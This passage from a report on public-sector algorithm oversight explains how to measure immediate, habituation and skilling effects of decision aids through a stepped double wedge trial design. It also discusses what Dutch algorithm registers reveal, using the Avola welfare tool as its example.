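| Had it since January, lost it that day | 75% |

The *immediate effect* is a gain of 8 points, from 80 to 88. The *habituation effect* is a loss of 5 points, from 88 to 83, perhaps because officials have stopped checking. The sum of the two is the *global effect*, a gain of 3 points from having the system all along. The *skilling effect*, the difference between officials who lose the system and those who never had it, is a loss of 5 points. A one-day trial would have measured only the immediate effect.

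Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design to estimate all four. The design randomly assigns officials to always have the system, never have it, start using it at different times, or stop using it at different times. Switching the system on and off from case to case is simpler but can mislead, because what an official learns from one case affects the next.

In the Colorado trial, the same teams saw scores for some households and not for others. The trial understated the benefit of the scores if seeing them led teams to think harder about family history in every case, and overstated it if teams lost the habit of piecing that history together themselves. The same question arises for the judge in Dane County. Wang and Baiocchi note that an earlier analysis found no sign that one case affected the next there, but that the test may have been too weak to detect such an effect.

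Their design gives less precise estimates than switching case by case, so it needs many officials, and a small municipality may not have enough. It assumes that one official's experience does not affect another's decisions, which is doubtful in an office where colleagues discuss cases. It also assumes that the system stays the same throughout, but suppliers may replace a language model several times a year. After such a change, an authority would have to repeat at least the inserted-error test.

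### Publishing what the tests find

Outsiders can judge an authority's review only if they know how it works and how well it works. Some governments now publish registers of their algorithms. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examined a Dutch city's register, which listed 18 systems in use, and concentrated on Avola, a rule-based tool that helps caseworkers decide eligibility for welfare benefits. Avola's entry covers the data and laws behind the tool, the caseworker's role in the final decision and the complaints procedure. It also mentions that the city has assessed the tool's effects on privacy and fundamental rights.

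Eight people from the city administration, civil society organisations and municipal ombudsmen's offices used the register and their own knowledge to map how the tool and its supervision fit together. They identified hazards that nobody could have seen from the register alone, including people losing benefits they were entitled to, the system getting worse over time, and claimants being unable to contest a wrong decision. Eight participants and one tool cannot show how common such gaps in registers are, but Rotterdam's auditors made a related complaint that it was unclear whom their city's register was meant to inform.

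De Troya and colleagues cite research in which registers were useful to the authorities themselves, because they had to list their systems and think about the risks. Ombudsmen and campaign groups may also get more from an entry than a claimant would, because they know what to ask for. They could ask much better questions if an entry stated not just that "a caseworker makes the final decision", but also that caseworkers caught 12 of 100 omitted documents in the last test, overrode 5 per cent of correct outputs, and had an average of 15 minutes per claim.
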